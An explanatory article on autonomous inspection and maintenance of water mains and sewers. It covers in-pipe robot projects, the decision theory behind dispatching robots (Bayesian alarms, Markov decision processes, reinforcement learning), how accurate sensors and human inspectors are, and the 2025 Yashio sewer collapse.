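# Autonomous Maintenance of Pipes and Sewers: Safety, Failure Modes and Accountability

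## What is autonomous maintenance of pipes and sewers, and how far has it got?

Autonomous maintenance of pipes and sewers is the use of sensors, software and robots to find and deal with faults in buried pipes with little or no human direction. Utilities, the companies and public bodies that own water and sewer networks, already measure flows and levels with sensors, and some use artificial intelligence (AI) to interpret the readings. Robots that travel inside pipes also exist. But a computer that uses the readings to identify a pipe that needs attention, then sends a robot there without human approval, is still mostly an idea.

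The size of the networks explains much of the interest. Pipebots, a British research programme on in-pipe robots, estimates that the United Kingdom has about a million kilometres of buried water and wastewater pipes. Europe has an estimated 3.2 million kilometres of sewers alone, according to *Robots to inspect Europe's sewers* in CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds. Few of these pipes are large enough for a person to enter. In Tallinn, a worker can walk through about 50 of the 3,000 kilometres of pipeline, the local utility's development manager said in ERR News' *Tallinn has 50 kilometers of walkable underground pipes*.

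### The pipes and how they fail

A water main carries drinking water under pressure from pumps or from the height of a reservoir. Because the main is always under pressure, even a small crack leaks continuously, and the water often drains off through the soil without reaching the surface. England and Wales lose about three billion litres a day through leaks, according to the University of Sheffield's *Tiny robots could help fix leaky water pipes*. New pipes can leak too. WaterTech Online's *Essex & Suffolk Water commission new raw water main* describes a 7.9-kilometre main in Essex that repeatedly failed its pressure tests before it entered service. Conventional leak detection found nothing, and engineers located the leaks only after releasing a device that drifts with the water and records sound. The two worst leaks were together losing about a million litres a day.

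Most sewers slope so that sewage runs down them by gravity, without pressure, and normally fills only part of the pipe. Wet wipes, congealed fat, silt and tree roots can narrow the pipe until sewage backs up and comes out at the lowest opening upstream, which may be a manhole or a bathroom drain. Heavy rain can have the same effect without a blockage, especially in combined sewers, which carry both stormwater and wastewater. Sewers can also collapse after soil washes in through cracks in the wall and the pipe gradually loses the ground that supported it.

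Delegates at an industry workshop summarised by Pipebots (2019) considered property flooding the most serious of these impacts and thought it essential to identify blockages and collapses quickly. In January 2026, a sewer collapse near Washington, D.C., sent over 240 million gallons of untreated sewage into the Potomac, probably the largest such spill in US history, according to *The Tiny Robot Designed to Solve a Massive Underground Crisis* (Downs and Finnegan, 2026).

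Where the land does not slope the right way, sewage has to be pumped uphill. It collects in an underground chamber called the wet well, and pumps push it through a pressurised pipe called the rising main to a point where it can flow by gravity again. A rising main can leak or burst like a water main, but it releases sewage. It is also hard to inspect because it runs full and the utility cannot easily take it out of use. Thames Water leads a £1.6m project to develop technology for inspecting rising mains while they are in use, which Pipebots describes as a way to plan repairs before a failure causes pollution.

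### How utilities find faults now

When the Pipebots programme began, many utilities managed their networks using old records of each pipe's location, age and material, along with any recent inspections. They typically acted only after a pipe had failed, according to Pipebots (2019). The standard tool for inspecting sewers is a camera on a small wheeled or tracked vehicle. A crew lowers it through a manhole, and an operator at the surface steers it by watching the video and notes each crack, root or deposit. The vehicle can travel only as far as the cable that carries the video back.

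This remains ordinary practice. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Более 50 км канализации в Петербурге обследовали роботы «Валли» с начала года* (2026) reported that the utility in St Petersburg, Russia, inspected more than 50 kilometres of sewer by camera in the first half of 2026. Its robots covered about 5 of those kilometres, with an operator driving them in real time. The inspections found around a thousand places that needed further attention, or about twenty per kilometre.

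Between inspections, a utility depends on complaints and alarms. For years, alarms at Southern Water, in the south of England, went off whenever the level in a wet well passed a fixed mark, according to Smart Water Magazine's *Turning an alarm flood into actionable alerts*. Heavy rain can raise the level past that mark just as a failing pump can, so the alarm alone does not show the cause. Work that follows a failure also makes up a large part of the cost. In Northern Ireland, about a quarter of the £23m spent on a sewer rehabilitation programme over five years went on unplanned jobs (Water Briefing, 2026).

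### From a sensor reading to a robot in the pipe

An autonomous system would have to join six steps: sense, interpret, decide, dispatch, act and report. Suppose fat is building up in a gravity sewer. A level sensor in an upstream manhole detects that the sewage is higher than usual (sense). Software compares the reading with the normal daily pattern and recent rainfall, and flags a probable blockage (interpret). A person or a program then decides whether to send a robot or a crew, which one, and how soon (decide). The order goes out (dispatch), and the robot or crew inspects the pipe and perhaps clears it (act). The findings go into the utility's records to inform later decisions (report).

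The dispatch decision is the choice of whether to send a robot or crew to a given pipe at a given time. A dispatch system is software that uses sensor readings and records to make these decisions.

"Autonomous" can therefore mean that a robot finds its own way along a pipe, or that software decides to send it there in the first place. Announcements about sewer robots seldom separate the two. Either ability can exist without the other, and they are at very different stages of development.

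Robots that find their own way have been on sale for some time. In 2009 the American company RedZone Robotics introduced SOLO, a battery-powered sewer crawler that Trenchless Technology, a trade magazine, calls the first autonomous one in the world. SOLO is an exception to Pipebots' 2019 statement that in-pipe inspection systems worldwide were manually operated and tethered. But people decide where SOLO goes, and RedZone Robotics' *Solo save time save money* describes an operator arriving with three or four units and setting them off in different directions.

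Estimates of the time saved vary widely and come from a seller, its trade press and a customer about to buy. RedZone claims twice the footage, and the trade magazine claims up to six times the daily output of ordinary camera inspection. Tampa Bay Water Atlas' *Here come the robots* reports that a city manager in St. Petersburg, Florida, where the council approved a $600,000 contract for the robots, expected to detect leaks three to four times faster.

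The French company Acwa Robotics has built a similar robot for water mains. CORDIS's *Autonomous robots deliver water network efficiencies* describes the company's aim as sparing utilities from replacing pipes "blind", when a kilometre of new pipe can cost between €200,000 and €1 million. According to Guiderdoni, the company's managing director, the robot inspected 550 metres of main at Dunkirk without interrupting the supply, recording the remaining thickness of the pipe wall as it went. This run was also a planned mission, which the company carried out with the local utility.

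The second kind of autonomy depends largely on the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each dispatch decision before it takes effect, so no robot is sent if that person doesn't respond. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the robot is sent unless that person intervenes.

### Self-repairing cities and Pipebots

The ambition to automate the whole chain is about a decade old in Britain. In October 2015 the University of Leeds announced a £4.2m project to make Leeds a "self-repairing city" (Prior, 2015, *Mini robots to repair potholes and pipes*). One strand proposed drones that would perch on tall structures and mend street lights, and another proposed repairing potholes automatically. A third, "Fire and Forget", proposed robots that would live in working utility pipes indefinitely and inspect, repair, meter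 and report. The team hoped that Leeds would become the first city in the world with fully autonomous maintenance by 2035 (University of Leeds, *Research spotlight*), and that streetworks would cause no disruption in British cities by 2050. The project's co-director, Raul Fuentes, nevertheless wanted "the stupidest robot that can do the job", reasoning that a simple machine has fewer ways to go wrong.

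Evan Ackerman, a senior editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, guessed that most of this would never happen. Ackerman saw no reason to use a drone to mend a street light when a crane would do, or to carry stones for filling a pothole, but considered the pipe robots "realistic and achievable". Deployable systems already did inspection, metering and reporting, but not indefinite operation or repair. Powering a robot indefinitely looked solvable to Ackerman, perhaps with a small turbine in the moving water. Ackerman was more doubtful about repair, because a robot might clean a pipe or break up a clog, but mending a crack would be a lot harder. Eleven years later, indefinite operation and repair are still unfinished.

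Pipebots continued the work on pipes on a larger scale. Kirill Horoshenkov, a professor of acoustics at the University of Sheffield, had the idea while leading the robotics work of an earlier water project, TWENTY65, and began assembling a team in 2017, according to the University of Sheffield's *Reducing roadworks with tiny robots*. The programme ran from March 2019 to February 2025 with public research funding and brought together the universities of Sheffield, Birmingham, Bristol and Leeds, according to Pipebots.

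Engineers have made progress on navigation. A 70-gram robot named Joey could find its way unaided through pipes as narrow as 7.5 centimetres, according to Robohub's *Smart Joey bots could soon swarm underground*. Pipebots describes a demonstration in which another robot detected a blockage by sound in a 6-metre pipe, drove itself to the blockage, and measured it with ultrasound.

The University of Sheffield lists the repair of leaks inside live mains as a separate project to develop the technology, although earlier in the same announcement it describes robots that diagnose and fix cracks autonomously. An engineer lowers a group of robots into the main through a hydrant. They explore the area, stay out of customers' connections and send their data to the engineer above ground.

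### The trial at Seaham

Pipebot Patrol, one of the projects that followed, comes closest to the robot that lives in the pipe. Northumbrian Water, a utility in north-east England, leads the project. Its partners include Southern Water, Thames Water, three local councils, three equipment and service companies and the University of Sheffield. The project costs £1.8m. The Ofwat Innovation Fund, the economic regulator's fund for new ideas in the water industry, awarded it £1,615,325, according to the fund's *Pipebot Patrol*.

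Fixed sensors detect a blockage once it has begun to hold back the flow. A robot that repeatedly passes the same spot could find the deposit while it is still small and locate it exactly. According to Pipebots' *Pipebot Patrol*, the partners planned to start with a tethered system in secure kiosks and later move to an untethered robot that navigates the network on its own. Work began in July 2024. By April 2025 the team was connecting the sensors to a control system based on a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer, and testing sensors for navigation and defect detection.

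Northumbrian Water then announced the first deployment in a live network. The robot was designed to inspect miles of pipe continuously over 30 days, according to the company's *Blockage detecting robot ready to patrol sewers*. Late in 2025 the team lowered it into a sewer at Seaham, on the Durham coast.

Northumbrian Water's 2026 update, *Roaming robot helps to detect pipework problems early*, reports encouraging results from the robot's early mapping, which had picked up the beginnings of build-ups and located them precisely. The robot was working in the sewer "for hours at a time", still far short of thirty days, and the team was looking for ways to keep it working longer.

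Northumbrian Water has given little evidence of how well the robot detects build-ups, though it calls the technology a "game-changer". It gave no count of the build-ups the robot found, those it missed, or its false alarms, and without these figures nobody can compare its performance with a camera crew's. The company's wastewater teams investigate the robot's findings and clear the pipe where necessary. Tools that would let the robot help with clearing may come in a future phase. The innovation fund expected the project to finish in June 2026, but no later results from Seaham appear to be public.

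### PIPEON and the 2030s

The European Union is funding a more ambitious attempt called PIPEON. According to Bay Zoltán Kutatóközpont, a Hungarian research centre taking part, the €8m project is led by Tallinn University of Technology, has 12 partners including Sheffield, and runs from January 2025 to January 2029. Its robots are meant to move over, through and above the wastewater, work for days on limited computing power, install flow monitors, and use mechanical arms to remove blockages of textiles and grease. According to the project's description, written before the robots were built, they are forecast to cut the cost of inspection at least tenfold and sewage spills into rivers by about 30 percent.

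Its leader, Maarja Kruusmaa, said in Water Europe's *Robots get smarter to work in sewers* that no existing robot could work without direct human intervention and also last for a long time in such a harsh and featureless place. SOLO does not contradict this, since its operator launches it for one inspection at a time. The partners plan to evaluate prototypes in several European sewer networks by the end of the project, and they expect widespread deployment only in the 2030s.

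### What is in service at the end of 2026

The first two links of the chain are in routine use at some utilities. Southern Water has replaced its fixed alarms with AI-generated alerts, which its staff act on. The University of Exeter's *Researchers develop AI to help South West Water detect pipeline problems* describes how the utility is using AI to interpret sewer surveys. Software mainly advises on the decision itself, and some of this software is still in research. AI:Liner, another EU project, is developing tools to help utilities choose when and where to inspect and rehabilitate their sewers, according to CORDIS. Self-driving inspection robots are sold commercially, robots that patrol continuously are on trial, and robots that clear and repair pipes autonomously are still in development. Software can also act on a network without a robot, as in Severn Trent's AI pump-control project.

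No utility appears to let software send a robot into a pipe without a person's approval. The nearest case is NI Water, Northern Ireland's public water utility, where software sends people. NI Water first introduced two software "bots" for repetitive office tasks, one of them in the department that manages work orders, and left complex cases to its staff (NI Water, 2020). It has since automated the handling of customers' reports of blocked sewers. Staff used to check each property's history by hand. About 74 percent of reports involved properties with no recent trouble, and those jobs could go straight to a contractor. The rest might need an investigation of the underlying cause. Software now handles a report in under a second, according to Safe Software's *NI Water saves 1678+ hours annually with intelligent robotic process automation*, so nobody has time to approve it.

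A second NI Water system has created more than 5,500 work orders for valves since September 2023, and it emails staff to keep them informed. This arrangement has a human on the loop if staff can cancel an order in time.

Safe Software, which sells the product behind these systems, reports a success rate above 99.999 percent for the blockage reports but does not define success. The figure most likely counts reports processed without a software error, so it probably doesn't measure how often the contractor needed to go. The decision is also much simpler than the one a dispatch system for robots would face, because a customer has already noticed the problem and the rule looks only at the property's history. The software does not handle problems that nobody has reported, such as a sewer silting up under an empty street.

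## How would a computer decide when to send a robot into a pipe?

When no customer has complained, a dispatch system must rely on its sensors and records. Because sensors can raise false alarms and miss real blockages, the software has to estimate the chance that something is wrong, then compare the expected savings from sending a robot with the expected cost. This calculation is simple for a single alarm, but it becomes much harder when the same pipe will need decisions for decades, or when thousands of pipes share one budget.

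### One alarm

Suppose a sensor in a manhole reports the sewage level once a day, and today it raises an alarm. The figures in this example are invented. On any given day, the sewer has a 0.5 percent chance of being blocked. The sensor raises an alarm on 90 percent of the days when the sewer is blocked and on 5 percent of the days when it is clear.

A 90 percent detection rate does not mean a 90 percent chance of a blockage. Out of 10,000 daily readings, 50 come from a blocked sewer, and the sensor raises an alarm for 45 of them. The other 9,950 come from a clear sewer, and about 498 of those set off the alarm anyway. Only 45 of the roughly 543 alarms are real, or 8.3 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

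p = (0.005 × 0.90) / (0.005 × 0.90 + 0.995 × 0.05) = 0.083

The system should send the robot when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

p × e × L > c + q × S

Here p is the chance of a blockage, e is the chance that the robot clears it in time, and L is the loss from the flood that would otherwise follow. The cost of sending the robot is c, the chance that it gets stuck is q, and the cost if it does is S. If e is 0.8 and L is £20,000, the expected benefit, peL, is £1,327. If c is £500, q is 1 percent and S is £30,000, the expected cost, c + qS, is £800. The system should send the robot because the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost.

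The computer should send a robot even though about eleven of every twelve such trips will be needless dispatches, which find a clear pipe. The opposite error is a missed dispatch, when no robot or crew goes to a pipe that needs attention. With these figures, a needless dispatch wastes £800 and a robot sent to a real blockage saves £16,000 on average, so sending one is worthwhile whenever the probability of a blockage, p, is above 5 percent.

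If the sensor raises false alarms on 20 percent of clear days instead of 5 percent, there are 1,990 false alarms alongside the 45 real ones. The chance that an alarm signals a real blockage falls to 2.2 percent, the benefit of sending the robot falls to £354, and the robot should not be sent. The decision changes at a false-alarm rate of about 8.6 percent, so a utility that has not measured its sensors' error rates can't know whether an alarm justifies sending the robot.

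If the chance of getting stuck is 3 percent, the cost rises to £1,400 and the robot should stay out. Halving L also reverses the decision. Part of L depends on how much weight to give harm that nobody is billed for, such as sewage in a river, and a person has to decide that before the software can calculate anything.

If the less reliable sensor raises a second alarm the next day, the chance of a blockage rises to 9.2 percent, which is enough to justify sending the robot. But this assumes that the sensor's errors on the two days are independent. Heavy rain could set off both alarms, as it did with Southern Water's old fixed alarms, and then the second would add little evidence of a blockage. Waiting for a second alarm also gives a real blockage another day to cause a flood.

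### Sending a robot just to look

The rule above compares one option with doing nothing. With several options, the software would calculate the net benefit of each and choose the option with the largest. If a crew with a jetting hose costs £1,200 and clears 95 percent of blockages in time, its net benefit after one alarm from the better sensor is £376, compared with £527 for the robot. The crew becomes the better choice once the chance of a blockage passes about 13 percent.

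This robot can clear a blockage, but robots that do so autonomously are still in development. A robot that only inspects doesn't prevent a flood by itself, so it is useful when its findings change what the utility does next.

Suppose that an inspection robot also has an expected cost of £800, always recognises a blockage, and reports quickly enough for a crew to follow. The utility would otherwise send the crew because of the alarm, but the inspection lets the crew stay at the depot in the 92 percent of cases where the pipe is clear. This saves £1,100 on average, so the inspection is worth its cost. After two independent alarms from the better sensor, the chance of a blockage is 62 percent and the inspection would save only £457 on average, so the utility should skip it and send the crew. On a day with no alarm, the inspection is worth about £9, because it would almost certainly find nothing.

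Engineers call this quantity the value of information. *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* (2020) shows that it is never negative for a decision-maker who follows the best possible policy. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the system can observe. An inspection still has to be worth more than it costs, and at each step the best policy picks the inspection with the highest net value.

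The same reasoning applies to permanent sensors. *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (2019) compares optional inspection visits with continuous monitoring, and one of its examples models a deteriorating port deck. A utility faces a similar choice between fitting more sensors and sending robots more often.

### Decisions over years

The single-alarm rule does not account for what happens afterwards. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a worn sewer has a 6 percent chance of collapsing in any year, that a collapse would cost £60,000, and that relining the sewer costs £5,000. Over one year, waiting costs £3,600 on average, which is less than relining, but the sewer will probably still be there next year, and still worn. Waiting one year and then relining costs about £8,100 on average, even after discounting next year's spending by 5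 percent, so the utility should reline now.

A Markov decision process is the standard way to set out such problems. It has four parts:

- the states the pipe can be in, such as sound, worn or collapsed
- the actions available in each state
- the transitions, which are the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action
- the costs of each action and each state

The transitions come from a deterioration model, which describes statistically how a pipe's condition worsens with age and use. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the next state. For example, if a pipe's age affects how fast it deteriorates, age has to be part of the state.

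The best policy follows from an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = minimum over actions a of [ C(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

V(s) is the lowest expected total cost from state s onwards. C(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the pipe will then be in state s′ at the next step. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. A computer can start with a guess for every V and recalculate the values until they barely change. The best action in each state is the one with the lowest expected total cost.

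*Markov Decision Process Approximation Methods for Water Distribution Network Inspection and Maintenance* (Seo, Eisenberg and Huang, 2026) applies this method to a model of the water network that joins St Thomas and St John in the US Virgin Islands. The islands' pipes largely lack sensors, but operators can read the levels in the storage tanks. The model's state therefore records whether each of three tanks is above or below its working level, and whether it is rising, falling or steady. At each step, the policy's options are to repair a given pipe or do nothing.

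The researchers tested time steps of between 1 and 120 hours and chose 46 hours. At that interval, adding older readings did little to improve the forecast of the next tank level, so the Markov assumption roughly held. A hydraulic simulation then showed how the tanks would respond to a broken pipe and when customers would lose their supply.

In the simulation, the best policy cost 44 to 87 percent less than repairing at every step, depending on the pipe, and 92 to 96 percent less than never repairing. For three of the four pipes, it called for a repair even when all the tanks looked normal. Tanks keep supplying customers for a while after a main breaks, so a main can be broken while the readings are still normal. Some readings also identified the broken pipe. For example, the Catch tank on St John fell below its working level while the Donoe tank on St Thomas stayed above its own only when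 the undersea pipe between the islands had failed.

The size of these savings is a poor guide to what a real utility would save. Seo and colleagues set both the repair cost and the penalty for lost service at an illustrative $10,000. They also gave each pipe a 5 percent chance of failing every day, or about one failure every three weeks, which is far more often than a working main should break. This failure rate can affect the results. When they varied it for the undersea pipe, more frequent failures led the policy to abandon expensive repairs sooner, presumably because each repair didn't last as long.

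### When nobody knows the pipe's condition

The tanks in the Virgin Islands give indirect evidence of the pipes' condition. The general method for making decisions when the condition is hidden is a partially observable Markov decision process. The software stores a probability for each condition the pipe might be in, together called a belief, and uses a policy to choose an action based on that belief. As time passes, the deterioration model shifts the belief towards worse conditions. After an inspection, the software updates the belief using Bayes' rule.

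*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small model. A component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed. The starting belief is a 60 percent chance that it is undamaged and a 40 percent chance that it is badly damaged. In each time step, an undamaged component has an 18 percent chance of becoming badly damaged, and a badly damaged one has a 13 percent chance of failing. After one step, the belief is about 49 percent undamaged, 46 percent badly damaged and 5 percent failed.

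The inspection that follows gives the right answer 80 percent of the time for an undamaged or badly damaged component and 95 percent of the time for a failed one. If it reports no damage, the component has a 90 percent chance of being undamaged and a 10 percent chance of being badly damaged. If it reports a failure, the chance that the component has failed is only 52 percent, because a badly damaged component produces the same report one time in ten and bad damage was much more likely than failure before the inspection. Depending on the costs, a second inspection could be worthwhile before an expensive repair.

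This version suits sewers because they can deteriorate for years without any outward sign. *Optimal inspection policies for sewer networks under resource constraints* (Keijzer, 2024) uses it to plan inspections. The problem becomes much harder to solve, though, because a belief can take any value between 0 and 100 percent, so the software can't list every case.

### Learning a policy by trial and error

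When there are too many states or beliefs to compute an exact solution, engineers often use reinforcement learning. A program called an agent makes decisions in a simulation, perhaps millions of times, and receives a penalty for every cost. It gradually adjusts its policy towards actions that lower the total cost. Deep reinforcement learning stores the policy in a neural network, which can respond to situations that weren't in its training. But the agent learns from a simulated pipe, so errors in the deterioration model can lead to a flawed policy.

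In *Maintenance Strategies for Sewer Pipes with Multi-State Degradation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jimenez-Roa, Simão and colleagues (2024) modelled the deterioration of concrete pipes using inspection records from Breda, a Dutch city with 25,727 sewer pipes. They then simulated a single pipe, 40 metres long and 20 centimetres in diameter, divided into one-metre segments. Each segment either had one of five levels of damage or had failed.

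Every six months the agent could do nothing, maintain the pipe or replace it. Maintenance returned segments at damage levels 3, 4 and 5 to level 2. The researchers set these costs:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Maintenance call-out | €500 |
| Maintenance of a segment at level 3, 4 or 5 | €500, €700 or €900 |
| Replacement of the pipe | €24,560 |
| Penalty for a failure | €100,000 |

The researchers trained two agents on different deterioration models. In Agent-E's model, a segment at a given damage level was equally likely to get worse at any age, while in Agent-G's model the risk could rise with age. They then tested both agents on a third model, in which the risk also changed with age.

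They compared the agents with three simple rules, all of which replaced the pipe if it failed. The condition rule called for maintenance once a tenth of the pipe had reached level 4 or a twentieth had reached level 5, and for replacement at age 70. Another rule called for maintenance every ten years, and the last did nothing until the pipe failed. These are the average costs over 100 simulated runs, in thousands of euros:

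| Policy | New pipe | 25-year-old pipe | 50-year-old pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 51.3 | 116.5 | 156.8 |
| Agent-G | 39.7 | 78.7 | 127.1 |
| Condition rule | 51.3 | 112.3 | 110.7 |
| Ten-year schedule | 42.5 | 78.9 | 159.8 |
| Replace on failure | 48.6 | 135.8 | 165.7 |

Agent-E never chose maintenance, whatever the pipe's age. For a 25-year-old pipe, its policy cost €116,500, 48 percent more than Agent-G's €78,700. Yet a utility could easily have accepted either agent's deterioration model. When Jimenez-Roa and colleagues compared the models with the inspection data, the typical error in the predicted probabilities was about 4 percentage points for Agent-E's model and 2.5 for Agent-G's.

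The results are weaker evidence that learned policies beat simple rules. Costs varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about €97,000 for Agent-G at age 25, so an average over 100 runs could easily be off by €10,000. The gap between the two agents at that age is probably real, but Agent-G's €200 advantage over the ten-year schedule is too small to distinguish from chance.

At age 50, the condition rule clearly beat Agent-E. It also beat Agent-G, but that lead could be due to chance. The researchers chose plausible settings for the simple rules but did not tune them, so a utility could probably improve those rules. These results suggest that an agent would have difficulty outperforming a sensible maintenance schedule or condition rule.

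The study also does not address when to inspect. Its agents always had data on the condition of every metre of pipe, so they never needed to send a robot to look. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues list inspection under uncertainty as future work.

Engineers can guard against Agent-E's problem by varying the deterioration model during training, so that the agent has to cope with many plausible versions of the pipe. They can also check a learned policy formally before using it, as *COOL-MC* (2026) does for a network of bridges.

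### Many pipes and one budget

The Breda agents managed one pipe as if it were the only one. A utility cannot manage all its pipes this way and carry out every resulting decision, because the pipes share a limited budget and a limited number of robots.

Fard and Yuan (2025), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints*, planned five years of sewer flushing for ten sewersheds in Ontario. A sewershed is an area that drains through its own group of sewers. The total budget was $500,000, with between $95,000 and $105,000 to spend each year. Flushing the largest sewershed cost about $104,000, which left no money for the others that year. The best plan was to flush it twice and never flush the second-largest.

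There are more than a quadrillion ways to schedule work on ten sewersheds over five years, although only about 2.25 million fit the budget. An exact solver could still find the best schedule. For larger networks, Fard and Yuan divided the work between two linked agents. One sets each year's spending, and the other ranks the sewersheds. A conventional optimisation program then selects the work that fits the year's budget.

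On a scale from 1 (pristine) to 5 (failed), this method achieved an average condition of 1.472 for ten sewersheds, where the best possible was 1.469. For twenty, it achieved 1.54, while a standard learning agent that treated every affordable combination as a separate action achieved 1.81. However, the model assumes that the utility knows the condition of every sewer. It also overstates the benefit of flushing by assuming that it restores a sewer to pristine condition, when in practice flushing can remove silt but can't repair a crack.

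Similar methods can handle far more assets. *Multi-Year Maintenance Planning for Large-Scale Infrastructure Systems* (Fard and Yuan, 2025) describes a single neural network that learns to plan maintenance for 68,800 road segments within an annual budget, and outperforms two conventional planning methods. Exact solutions are becoming practical for larger systems too. *Probabilistic Hazard Analysis Framework with Stochastic Optimal Control* (Jodha and Papakonstantinou, 2026) describes a method whose computing time grows in proportion to the number of structures instead of exponentially, if each structure deteriorates independently of the others. Neighbouring pipes may not meet that condition, since a leak from one can wash away the soil that supports another.

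Another approach gives each component its own agent. This makes large systems manageable, but the agents may coordinate badly. Bhustali and colleagues measured how much this adds to costs in systems of four components, which were small enough to calculate a near-optimal central plan. When the system needed all four components to work, separate agents cost only 0.3 percent more than the central plan on average. When any one component was enough, they cost 10.3 percent more, because the agents had to coordinate which components to maintain and which to let fail. They still did better than a carefully tuned inspection-and-repair rule.

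One of the better policies for the system that needed only one working component used no inspections. It repaired two components every five time steps and let the other two, which were more expensive to maintain, fail. That makes sense when a spare can take over. It would suit a branching sewer poorly, because sewage from upstream often has only one way out. It would suit a looped water network better, because many customers can be supplied by more than one route.

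### Where should the robot go next?

A robot can be in only one pipe at a time, even if the budget covers several jobs a year. If two alarms arrive together, the cost of sending the robot to one pipe includes the benefit it could have provided at the other. In the invented example, one trip had a net benefit of £527. If a trip to a second pipe has a net benefit of £1,000 and the robot can reach only one pipe in time, it should go to the second.

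The order of visits can also affect how far damage spreads. Estrada-Garcia and Shen (2026), in *Multi-Stage Stochastic Optimization and Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Dynamic Inspection*, model several inspection vehicles serving a system in which a failure can spread to neighbouring components. They plan routes and timing together, and compare mathematical optimisation with reinforcement learning. A sewer robot would face a similar problem if a blockage backed sewage up into other pipes.

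*Dynamic Repair and Maintenance of Heterogeneous Machines Dispersed on a Network* (Tian and Shone, 2026) covers the closest equivalent to a single robot with many pipes. One repairer looks after machines in different places, and travel and repair times are uncertain. The repairer can change course on the way to one machine if another becomes more urgent. A sewer robot might have to reverse a long way before it could change course.

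The software starts with a simple formula that scores each machine and sends the repairer to the best one. It then simulates the alternatives to look for a better choice. If the simulations don't identify the best action with enough confidence, the software follows the formula. In numerical experiments this combination came close to the best possible performance, even when conditions changed 100 times a second. Pipes change far more slowly, so computing speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. But the repairer in the model always knows the state of every machine, and no utility has such complete information about its pipes.

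## How accurate are the sensors and models, compared with the people they would replace?

A dispatch system has to act on alarms, images and predictions that are sometimes wrong. The right decision can depend on how often they are wrong, as the single-alarm example showed. A utility therefore needs to know how often each input misses a real fault and how often it reports a fault that isn't there. It needs the same two figures for its staff, because people make both mistakes too.

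### Level alarms and leak detectors

South West Water has about 12,000 level monitors in its manholes. According to the University of Exeter, the monitoring software learns what is normal for each part of the network, and crews can often reach a suspected blockage before customers notice it. The university's announcement includes no count of missed blockages or false alarms.

With this many monitors, even a small error rate creates a lot of work. If each monitor gave one reading a day and raised a false alarm on 5 percent of clear days, the utility would get about 600 false alarms a day. At 0.1 percent, it would still get 12. A utility could estimate its rates of false alarms and misses from its own records of when crews found a clear pipe and when a flood occurred beside a monitor that had raised no alarm.

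Acoustic leak detectors are just as hard to judge from published figures. Conventional leak detection missed large leaks at the new main in Essex, but one case isn't enough to tell how often that happens. The engineers there at least knew from failed pressure tests that something was wrong, but a main already in service might give no such warning.

### How often inspectors are wrong

Researchers have measured inspectors' errors more thoroughly than those of sensors and models. *The consistency of visual sewer inspection data* (Dirksen, Clemens and colleagues, 2012) found that inspectors miss about 25 percent of the defects in a sewer and report a defect that isn't there in a few percent of cases. According to *Sewer Asset Management*, a set of TU Delft course slides, experience made no difference to these rates, and inspectors were more likely to describe a defect incorrectly than correctly.

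*Evaluation of uncertainties in sewer condition assessment* (Caradot, Rouault and colleagues, 2017) estimated how such mistakes affect a pipe's overall grade. It used records from Braunschweig, a German city that had inspected almost half its pipes at least twice. For 891 pipes, the two inspections were no more than three years apart, too short a time for much deterioration. More than a third of these pipes received a different grade the second time.

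Nobody dug up the pipes to find out which grade was right. Instead, the researchers calculated which error rates would best reproduce the pattern of agreement and disagreement, assuming that the two inspections were independent. These are their estimates:

| Real condition | Graded too well | Graded correctly | Graded too badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | – | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 14.2% | 58.8% | 27.0% |
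| 3 | 19.4% | 70.1% | 10.5% |
| 4 (worst) | 20.9% | 79.1% | – |

Out of 1,000 pipes like these, about 122 would be in the worst condition, which calls for immediate rehabilitation. Inspectors would grade about 97 of them correctly and give the other 25 too good a grade. They would also put about 45 less damaged pipes in the worst grade, so nearly a third of the pipes they marked as urgent would not be urgent.

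Across the whole city, the errors largely cancel out. Inspectors rated 14.1 percent of the pipes as being in the worst condition, and the estimated true share was 12.2 percent. This is accurate enough for setting a budget, but a dispatch system has to identify which pipes are in that condition.

The estimates may overstate the inspectors' accuracy. If a defect is hard to see on any camera survey, both inspectors will probably miss it, and the method will count their agreement as evidence that they were right. Camera surveys also can't show a cavity in the soil behind the pipe wall.

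### The collapse at Yashio

On 28 January 2025, a road caved in at an intersection in Yashio, north of Tokyo, and a truck fell into the hole. Sewage and hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas, hindered the rescue, and it took about three months to recover the body of the 74-year-old driver. The authorities asked some 1.2 million people upstream to limit their sewer use for about two weeks, according to the investigation committee's final report (2026).

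Inspectors had checked both the road and the sewer beneath it. In November 2020, a survey found no cavities at the site in the top 1.5 metres below the road surface, according to an interim report from MLIT, Japan's infrastructure ministry. But the sewer was under about 10.6 metres of soil. After a camera was floated through the sewer in fiscal 2021, the prefecture concluded that the pipe did not need immediate repair, The Japan Times (2025) reported.

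The grit that settled at the treatment works was another clue. It averaged 0.29 tonnes a day from 2015 to 2019 and 0.40 tonnes a day from 2020 to 2024, according to a summary of the findings from Saitama Prefecture. Soil washing into a sewer could cause such an increase. But the treatment works received sewage from a large network, so nobody could tell from the grit alone which pipe was letting in soil. There was also no marked change just before the collapse that could have served as an alarm.

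According to Jiji Press' *Pipe Corrosion Confirmed as Cause of 2025 Saitama Sinkhole* (2026), the committee concluded that corrosion in the sewer had caused the collapse. It found that people could have anticipated the rising risk by paying more attention than usual, but that the sinkhole itself was not necessarily predictable. In *八潮市で起きた道路陥没のメカニズム* (2026), a lecture on how the collapse happened, Kuwano explained that the cavity was too deep for surveys from the road and that finding a cavity from inside a sewer is inherently difficult. Software examining the same footage might have graded the corrosion differently, but it could not have detected a cavity behind the sewer wall either.

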